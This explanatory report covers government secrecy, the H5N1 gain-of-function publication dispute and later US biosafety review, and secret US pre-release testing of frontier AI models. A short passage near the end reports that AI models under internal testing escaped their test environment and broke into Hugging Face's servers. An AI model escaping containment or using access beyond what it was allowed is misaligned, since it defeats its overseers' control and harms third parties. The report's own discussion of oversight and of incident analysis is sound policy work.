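Renewal has also become less routine in the United States. Congress renewed Section 702 with few changes in 2012, fought over it in 2024 and refused to renew it in June 2026. Disclosures about the programme, including Snowden's in 2013 and later court opinions on FBI misuse, probably contributed more to this change than the expiry dates did. But the expiry dates gave legislators who had read the disclosures an occasion to act on them.

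### Expiry dates for the secrets themselves

Secrecy can have an expiry date too. But while a power with a sunset clause ends if Congress does nothing, a secret document stays closed to outsiders until officials release it, whatever its legal status. Missing the September deadline for the surveillance opinion had no automatic consequence, so EPIC had to sue. Congress could change the default by letting the court publish its own redacted version after the 180 days, or by barring a new certification until the last opinion is public.

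The main US rule is automatic declassification. Under the Obama administration's 2009 order, records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can ask an interagency panel to exempt information in nine categories, which include codebreaking, war plans, weapons of mass destruction and current weaknesses in infrastructure.

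Records come out late partly because a single record often contains several agencies' secrets. When the government created a National Declassification Center at the end of 2009, the backlog was more than 350 million pages. The centre finished assessing those pages four years later, but it withheld many, and archivists still had to prepare others before anyone could read them.

This system does not cover information about the design of nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 keeps secret, with no expiry date, until the government decides it is safe to release. That is defensible, because a bomb design can remain useful to an attacker for generations. But in 1998 Congress ordered agencies to search old records page by page for nuclear secrets unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any. The searches slowed the release of ordinary papers stored in the same boxes.

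The reasons for a decision usually become safe to publish much sooner than a dangerous method does. In the invented case, the law could require the reasons to be published once the controllers were repaired, or after a fixed period such as one year if that came first, so that a single slow utility could not keep them secret indefinitely. The sequence of requests might have to stay secret longer if it also worked on other models.

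A fixed date for publishing a technique that makes a virus more transmissible could easily be wrong. Better vaccines could make the technique less dangerous, while cheaper laboratory equipment could let more people use it. Periodic review by biologists suits it better than a fixed date, provided that officials keep the method in a separate file and publish the rest on time.

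## How did biology handle results thought too dangerous to publish?

The technique for making a virus more transmissible is a real example. In 2011 two research groups submitted papers on how they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because flu spreads among them much as it does among people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

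H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of whom had been infected by birds. Nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. In 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments on how it might do so, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. NIH then helped pay for both studies.

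The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed the papers in autumn 2011. In December it objected to publishing the methods, MDedge reports. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that health officials needed to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, so the board wanted that finding published. Of the five layers, it wanted to withhold only the technical detail, which would have let other people make such a virus.

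It could only advise, because the research was not classified. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government restricts federally funded basic research only by classifying it. The journals agreed to wait, but they wanted the government to find a way to get the full papers to the scientists who needed them.

### Why nobody could share the full papers

Laboratories that track H5N1 in birds and people needed the missing details to recognize dangerous changes in the wild virus, just as the utilities in the invented case need a description of the flaw to repair it. But no system existed for sharing sensitive biological findings with selected readers, and the NSABB noted that many of the obstacles to creating one were legal. Export-control law exempts published research but can require a licence to send unpublished technical data abroad. Classifying the papers would have made sharing harder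 still, because many of the people who needed them were foreigners without US clearances.

Somebody would also have had to hold the full text, decide which laboratories in which countries could receive it, and stop recipients from passing it on. If hundreds of people had received it, it probably would not have stayed secret for long.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They concluded that publishing both in full after a delay would do more for public health than publishing redacted versions quickly. They also wanted flu researchers to extend a voluntary pause on such experiments, which had begun in January, while experts reviewed laboratory safety and explained the work to the public. Fouchier, Kawaoka and several other influenza specialists in the group had an interest in keeping their field open, but the group correctly objected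 that nobody could set up a sharing system quickly.

### The vote of March 2012

Both groups revised their papers, and the NSABB reconsidered them in a closed session on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority argued that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data suggested that knowing about particular mutations could improve surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information.

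The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered virus did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, which made his paper "immediately and directly enabling". They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, because his group had used weaker strains. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and surveillance teams who concentrated on the laboratory mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was too slow anyway to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

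The members heard a classified security briefing and saw unpublished epidemiological data. NIH (2012) listed "relevant security information" among what the members had considered, but the public never learned what it was. The briefing evidently did not settle the matter, since the members still split 12 to 6. None of the majority's published reasons mentions intelligence about a particular attacker. Outsiders could therefore assess most of the stated argument, but could not tell whether the briefing had changed anyone's vote.

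One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka instead credited the reversal to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. A new federal policy may also have contributed. The day before the vote was announced, the government told agencies to routinely review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The board had long wanted officials to catch such problems before a manuscript existed.

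*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted an export licence.

### Would redaction have worked?

Redaction could not have kept the method secret for good. It was public knowledge by December 2011 that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and both groups had used techniques that the NSABB described as well known. Fouchier had described the results at a conference in Malta that September, before the board reviewed the paper. A skilled team with a secure laboratory could probably have worked out the rest.

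Redaction would have been a bigger obstacle to less skilled people, because a tested method spares them many failed attempts. That is the best argument for the December advice. It is hard to say how long the obstacle would have lasted, because other scientists kept working on related questions. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, point to a 2024 paper on how the H5N1 strain found in cattle could come to bind to human cells. That paper covers a different strain and only part of what a virus needs to spread among people, but it shows that redacting two papers would not have kept related findings from being published.

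With no system for sharing the full papers, redaction would also have kept the details from health laboratories more reliably than from a determined government weapons programme. Even so, a delay of a few years might have been worthwhile if surveillance laboratories could have read the full papers in the meantime. In March the NSABB urged the government to build a secure way of sharing such results, because it expected more soon.

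### A pause with a public debate

Flu researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013, and US officials then published rules for deciding which of these experiments to fund, WFDD reports. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for a wider group of gain-of-function studies, which give an organism new or stronger traits. The pause covered studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *High-Risk Research*, a January 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

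The debate during the pause was unusually open. The NSABB held public meetings, the National Academies held two public symposiums, and NIH commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits. In 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review. It recommended that a multidisciplinary panel review proposals for such research before they were funded, and that the government use an advisory body designed for transparency and public engagement. It also asked officials to consider extending oversight to privately funded work.

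Decisions about individual projects were less open. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes internal emails from mid-2016 in which an NIH committee discussed whether experiments proposed at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed stricter scrutiny. The committee let them proceed without checking further. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, so its reading of the emails is not neutral, but the public could not follow the committee's work at the time.

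### Unnamed reviewers

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 (KPBS, *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*, 2017), and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a new review system.

1. A funding agency such as NIH looked for proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more harmful and that could cause a pandemic.
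2. It sent them to a group of HHS officials, who applied eight published criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, and no safer method could answer the same question equally well.
3. The group made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

HHS did not publish the reviewers' names or explain how they had applied the criteria. By September 2022 the group had reviewed only three proposals, possibly because nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers could take the phrase to mean that a dangerous result was more likely than not, and others that it was certain.

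In 2018 the group approved two H5N1 projects in the same Dutch and Wisconsin laboratories that had started the dispute. The public found out in February 2019, when *Science* reported the approvals. Two critics, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby of the Center for Health Security, responded in The Washington Post that the public must know about work that could accidentally start a pandemic. *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, summarizes their response.

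On March 5, NIH (2019) responded with a statement on its commitment to transparency that defended the experiments as a way to stay ahead of natural flu. Officials soon publicized the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. In January 2020, HHS asked the NSABB how to balance security and openness. Two years later, officials changed the assignment to a general review of the rules.

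### Should the public know who the reviewers are?

The chair of the review group told GAO that confidentiality protected its members' privacy and safety, as well as the integrity of the process. Officials added that staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. Officials also wanted to protect applicants' unpublished ideas and let reviewers criticize proposals candidly.

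These are good reasons for hiding names, individual remarks and experiments that the government has not yet funded, but not for hiding from the public the reviewers' fields or how they weighed the risks of a funded project. GAO could not establish whether the group had the right expertise. HHS withheld the names even from GAO, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, although auditors could have checked the members' qualifications without publishing anything.

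One compromise is to publish a list of reviewers without disclosing who assessed which proposal. This works well for ordinary grants, where many reviewers handle thousands of applications. It would have given much less protection here, because the group was small and reviewed three cases in five years, so anyone who knew its members would have known roughly who had approved each one. HHS could have dealt with most of the safety problem by publishing the members' qualifications and a signed statement that they had no conflicts of interest, and giving their names only to GAO and Congress.

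Officials have since moved towards naming reviewers. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that in June 2025 NIH began posting the membership of local biosafety committees, which review experiments at universities and other institutions, and that it now expects those institutions to publish the committees' minutes. As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 advice on the department's own review group. FDA officials told GAO that they did not publish more about their risk reviews because no rule required it.

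### From redacting papers to stopping experiments

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced rules that would send more experiments to special review, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). On May 5, 2025, the day before the rules took effect, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days. NIH suspended the affected projects in June, but the replacement policy took more than 14 months.

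*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, or substantially risk, results such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The policy counts an information hazard as one possible harm. It applies before an experiment takes place, much earlier than the NSABB could act in 2011, when the experiments were already done and the question was whether to redact the papers.

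Work that might produce one of these results, but doesn't clearly fall under the ban, goes to a single review board. The board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. It should normally decide within 90 days. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The policy calls the board an "independent third-party" body, but the agencies that fund the research set it up and officials may sit on it. The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, would instead create a review board by statute.

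Scientists disagreed about the new policy. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad categories would hold back work on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed it and noted that it would bar experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls, said agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

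Agencies had until October 18 to set up the board and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. In mid-November, the projects NIH had flagged were still on hold until NIH set its own requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes. The new system's openness will depend heavily on the agencies' guidance and on how much the board includes in its yearly reports.

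### Biological data and AI

A dangerous result can now spread through a dataset as well as a paper, because developers train AI models on genetic sequences and measurements of what they do. The July 2026 policy covers purely computational research only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a US list of concern. It also applies when someone proposes to make a dangerous organism that a model has designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the field, but that the administration did not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology.

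In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into security levels. Most data would remain open, but only approved users could access new data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as transmissibility. This is close to the sharing system the NSABB asked for in 2012.

Some developers already leave data out of training voluntarily. Evo 2's developers trained the model on the genomes of many species but excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on published viral sequences. Leaving out data that anyone can download is therefore a weak safeguard, much like redacting a method that experts can reconstruct. Controls are more likely to work on data that nobody has released yet. But the scientists who track outbreaks or design vaccines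 may need that data too, so somebody would again have to decide who gets access.

### Which decisions did critics accept?

The table compares the phases on each of the five layers. The last column shows what the 2026 policy requires, because the new board has no record to judge.

| Layer | H5N1 review, 2011–12 | Funding pause, 2014–17 | HHS review from 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
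| Existence | Public | Public | System public, first approvals undisclosed until 2019 | Public |
| Rules | Board's general approach public | Debated in public | Criteria public, their application not | Public |
| Participants | Board members and researchers named | Advisers named | Reviewers unnamed | Reviewers named |
| Outcomes and reasons | Votes and both sides' reasons published | Advice and reasons published, many project decisions private | Projects eventually listed, risk reviews withheld | Yearly report on recommendations |
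| Technical detail | Withheld, then published | Not the main issue | Proposals confidential | Withheld where sensitive |

The rules that came out of the public debate won some acceptance. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, members of a scientists' group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought the 2017 principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. By 2019 critics were attacking the first approvals under those rules, partly because officials had kept the approvals quiet. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee that the US system was arguably the most rigorous in the world, but outsiders had little means of checking that for the 2017 reviews.

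Openness may not explain the whole difference. The public debate produced general rules, while the closed group decided on individual experiments, and people agree more easily about rules, as Thompson conceded. Lipsitch had opposed this kind of flu research for years and would probably have objected to the two approvals even if HHS had announced them at once. Publishing the risk reviews would at least have let critics argue about the experiments' dangers instead of guessing how officials had judged them.

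The NSABB's March 2012 decision is the more useful comparison because it also concerned particular experiments. The members argued in private, as the Federal Reserve's committee once did, and then published their votes and the reasons on both sides. Six of the 18 remained opposed to publishing Fouchier's paper, and Osterholm thought the hearing had been unfair. But anyone could read why the members disagreed and, once the papers came out, check the members' claims about the virus against the data.

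## What happened when US testing of frontier AI models went secret?

US officials have slowly begun to name the people who review dangerous biology and to publish the rules those reviewers apply. In 2026, however, they became more secretive about testing frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day.

The government's main tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Developers voluntarily let it test their models. It published assessments of what models could do, including reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and some senior officials pushed to give security more weight in the testing.

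### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build the following system.

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how capable a model is in cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
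2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to use the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

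The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmark. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. But the order elsewhere leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and one of these, export control, soon mattered more than the framework.

The order also directed officials to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could pool reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. In the invented case, the utilities might learn about their faulty controllers through a clearinghouse like this.

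### From published assessments to a hidden framework

The White House had started to restrain CAISI before the order. In April it forced out the office's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. A week later the announcement was no longer on its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

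In the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. In November it still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

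On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave the company ninety minutes to comply. The directive led to a worldwide suspension of both. The bureau had never before used its export-control power to control access to an AI model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of trusted partners whose names the government did not publish. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

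CAISI seems to have had little influence on the suspension. It had apparently tested the model days before, and its head had either briefed officials on what the model could do or received such a briefing. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This account is a journalist's reconstruction, and officials have published nothing that would let readers check it.

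Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who those partners were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in early July.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August. On August 3 a White House official conceded that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials previewed it the next day to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. At that point, the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but officials were considering including them.

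### Is a voluntary framework secret law?

If developers are free to refuse the review, the framework is not binding and therefore not secret law, and officials hardly need a statute to ask for cooperation.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers are not really free to refuse the government's requests. They have seen it shut down a competitor's best models in ninety minutes, so they have good reason to treat those requests as orders. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president holding this power without clear rules or authority from Congress.

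OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it. The company had worked with government testers since the Biden administration and was lobbying for more resources for CAISI, so it would probably have agreed to some testing without any threat. But Altman did not want a limited launch, and the shutdown two weeks earlier is the most likely reason OpenAI accepted one so quickly.

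If Conner is right, the framework works like secret law for only some companies. The largest developers know at least its outline because officials presented it to them. A smaller developer may not know whether its next model will need a review, and a hospital network or software firm that wants early access doesn't know how to qualify. The secrecy may even benefit the companies at the August meeting.

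### Thirty records, none released

On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on September 1 after receiving no records. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to finish their search by September 15 and release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

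The group asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority, but not for the classified tests or the threshold. It argued that the records would be useless if released on ordinary deadlines, because several more models would pass through review before a normal case ended. Legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were also due to lapse on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. An official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

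In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. It attached a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index.

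| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security, the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

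The national-security claim over the framework is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The national-security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified. Officials can classify a record after someone requests it, but under the Obama administration's 2009 order they must do so document by document, with a senior official directly involved. The office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, close to the standard for Top Secret, yet officials had already presented the framework to company executives at a meeting.

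The 2015 law also seems a poor fit. It protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, whereas officials wrote the framework themselves.

The claim about internal deliberation is stronger for the draft order, which includes discussion with government lawyers, than for a finished policy. A 2013 case is a helpful precedent for Protect Democracy. Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. She warned that withholding it would mean governing by "secret law".

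The draft order is also the only record the government offered as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the search was thorough, the agencies have no finished document explaining what law allows them to do this. That is possible if they regard the arrangement as voluntary, but it would leave Congress with no legal explanation to examine.

The office's strongest case for withholding information is on the trusted partners, because it says their names come from confidential customer lists. It could probably still publish how many partners there are and what kinds of work they do. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these exemptions.

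### Which parts need to be secret?

The government has withheld something from each of the five layers.

| Layer | Public | Withheld | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The order, the framework, the clearinghouse | Whether a particular model went through review, unless someone chooses to say | Little |
| Rules | The 30-day limit, the clause on licensing | The framework's text, the threshold, the criteria for partners, the legal authority | Little, though a developer could design a model to stay just under an exact threshold |
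| Participants | The agencies, and companies that have spoken up | The full list of developers, the trusted partners | The names of organizations to rob of an unreleased model |
| Outcomes and reasons | The June suspension, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Most test results, and the reasons for approving or delaying a model | Anything from nothing to a useful hint, depending on the detail |
| Technical detail | Almost nothing | The tests and the attacks that worked | A great deal |

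The framework is a shallow secret, since the public knows that it exists and roughly what it is for. An individual review can be a deep secret, where the public doesn't even know that it happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that it took place. The public only knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman mentioned it.

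The case for keeping technical details secret is very strong. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network has to contain a realistic network and a way in, so publishing it would give attackers a worked example. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless. If a new model can find a flaw in thousands of computers, giving trusted partners early access lets them use it to find and repair the flaw before attackers can exploit it.

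A columnist for Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start on its own cyberattacks and on defences, and that it would want to keep both private. That helps explain the secrecy but does less to justify it. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so its director might prefer to leave a newly discovered flaw unrepaired. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review serves the utilities or the NSA's hackers.

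None of these arguments justifies keeping the rules secret. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret because security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. That is a reason to withhold the tests, but not the criteria for becoming a trusted partner or the procedure for contesting a decision.

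Critics mainly complain that nobody can show a decision violated the criteria if the criteria aren't known. A developer whose model the government delays cannot argue that the model falls below the threshold, and a company that officials reject as a partner cannot show that a rival with the same qualifications was accepted. Conner gives the example of a government that secretly lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

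These cases are hypothetical, and the evidence of actual favouritism is mixed. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, which gave it a motive to treat Anthropic harshly. But it also restricted OpenAI's next models despite having no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, which suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do. Officials would benefit most from publishing their reasons if their motives were good, because they currently cannot prove that they were.

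Some people who want more openness are not critics of the administration. On June 30, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He backed the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Citing competition with China, he argued that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and that private researchers could build on its findings.

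Budd also read one sentence of the order differently from other readers. The sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, just after a passage on setting the threshold and sharing test results. Budd took it to mean that the director decides when to share results, while others take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The framework may well settle the question, but the public can't check it.

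In September a coalition of groups also urged Trump to publish the framework. Its letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the administration's efforts to develop AI safely.

### How Britain publishes its results

The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same models and regularly publishes its findings. On December 1, 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can safely try attacks. This one imitated a well-protected company, and the testers had not planted a way in.

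Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute said the task was easier because it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models more initial access than intended. It concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities.

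A reader can judge from this how serious the danger is and how far to discount the result, without learning which flaws the models found or how they exploited them. Attackers learn that the models are worth stealing or tricking, which is an attention hazard, but OpenAI's rating had already revealed this.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Americans. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. The British institute also has no direct regulatory power, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release. Developers might cooperate less willingly if a published result could block a release.

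Even so, the United States could copy most of the British practice, since CAISI published assessments until June. The NSA could keep its tests classified and still report how many of them a model passed and under what conditions.

British testing may also depend on American rules. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could delay the British tests, from which the American public currently learns the most about American models.

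AI companies have also disclosed a good deal. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page account on August 26. The same day, METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's unredacted reports, published its own analysis with another research group, Redwood Research. The two groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. A past incident is easier to describe safely than a flaw that hasn't been fixed, because the victim has had time to make repairs. But Protect Democracy points out that researchers working on the problem still cannot find out whether the government's review tests for it.

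### Five questions and an outside assessor

The governance consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026), she proposes standards for judging any such review.

| Question | De Mooy's standard |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides |
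| How long can a review last? | Set a maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials name a legal power and give their grounds |
| Who gets early access? | Publish the criteria for choosing partners |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Give written reasons with narrow redactions, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | Publish yearly figures on reviews, their length and their outcomes, report to Congress, and announce any restriction promptly |

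Her first standard has a precedent in US export rules. For decades, these rules have set public limits for products such as encryption software, where the limit is based on key length, while the government has kept its methods of assessing them classified. A company could therefore work out whether it needed a licence without knowing how the NSA broke codes.

A similar number is harder to find for AI. Earlier rules and bills set a threshold for the computing used to train a model, often 10²⁶ operations. Developers know in advance how much computing they will use, but that amount is a poor measure of danger. They can stay just below the threshold, and better methods achieve more with the same computing. A small amount of further training can also give a finished model new abilities. De Mooy would therefore use a published number only as a first screen and add tests of what the model can do.

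De Mooy's most demanding standard is release by default. In the invented case, the utilities need 90 days to repair their controllers, so a 30-day review would end long before they finished. Officials could still hold the model back, but on day 30 they would have to name the law that allowed it and give their reasons. Testers who have found something worrying might run out of time to prove it. De Mooy allows a limited delay to gather more evidence, which mostly solves this problem. Without any default, a developer whose review drags on has no decision to appeal.

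She also wants consequences if officials fail to report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would trigger a sunset clause that returned the whole arrangement to legislators.

De Mooy's plan relies on the government to report accurately on itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes an outside check on the tests. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with technical expertise can catch mistakes. She would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on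 what an organization does.

The research centres have secure buildings, suitable staff and existing contracts, so the plan could start quickly. They don't take money from AI developers, which removes one conflict of interest, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch a badly designed test but would be less likely to object publicly if officials misused a good one. The published criteria for partners would do more to prevent favouritism, because a rejected company could check whether it met the criteria.

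### What Congress might do

Conner thinks only Congress can settle who has this power. He would let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They would therefore return much of the work to a civilian department after a year in which security officials had taken it over.

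- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

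Schiff's bill would openly create a licence, which the June order says it does not do. The bill is stricter than the present arrangement but could be fairer to developers, because courts can usually review a formal refusal. A company that has "volunteered" to wait has no decision to challenge. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would learn far more than outside testers do, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings.

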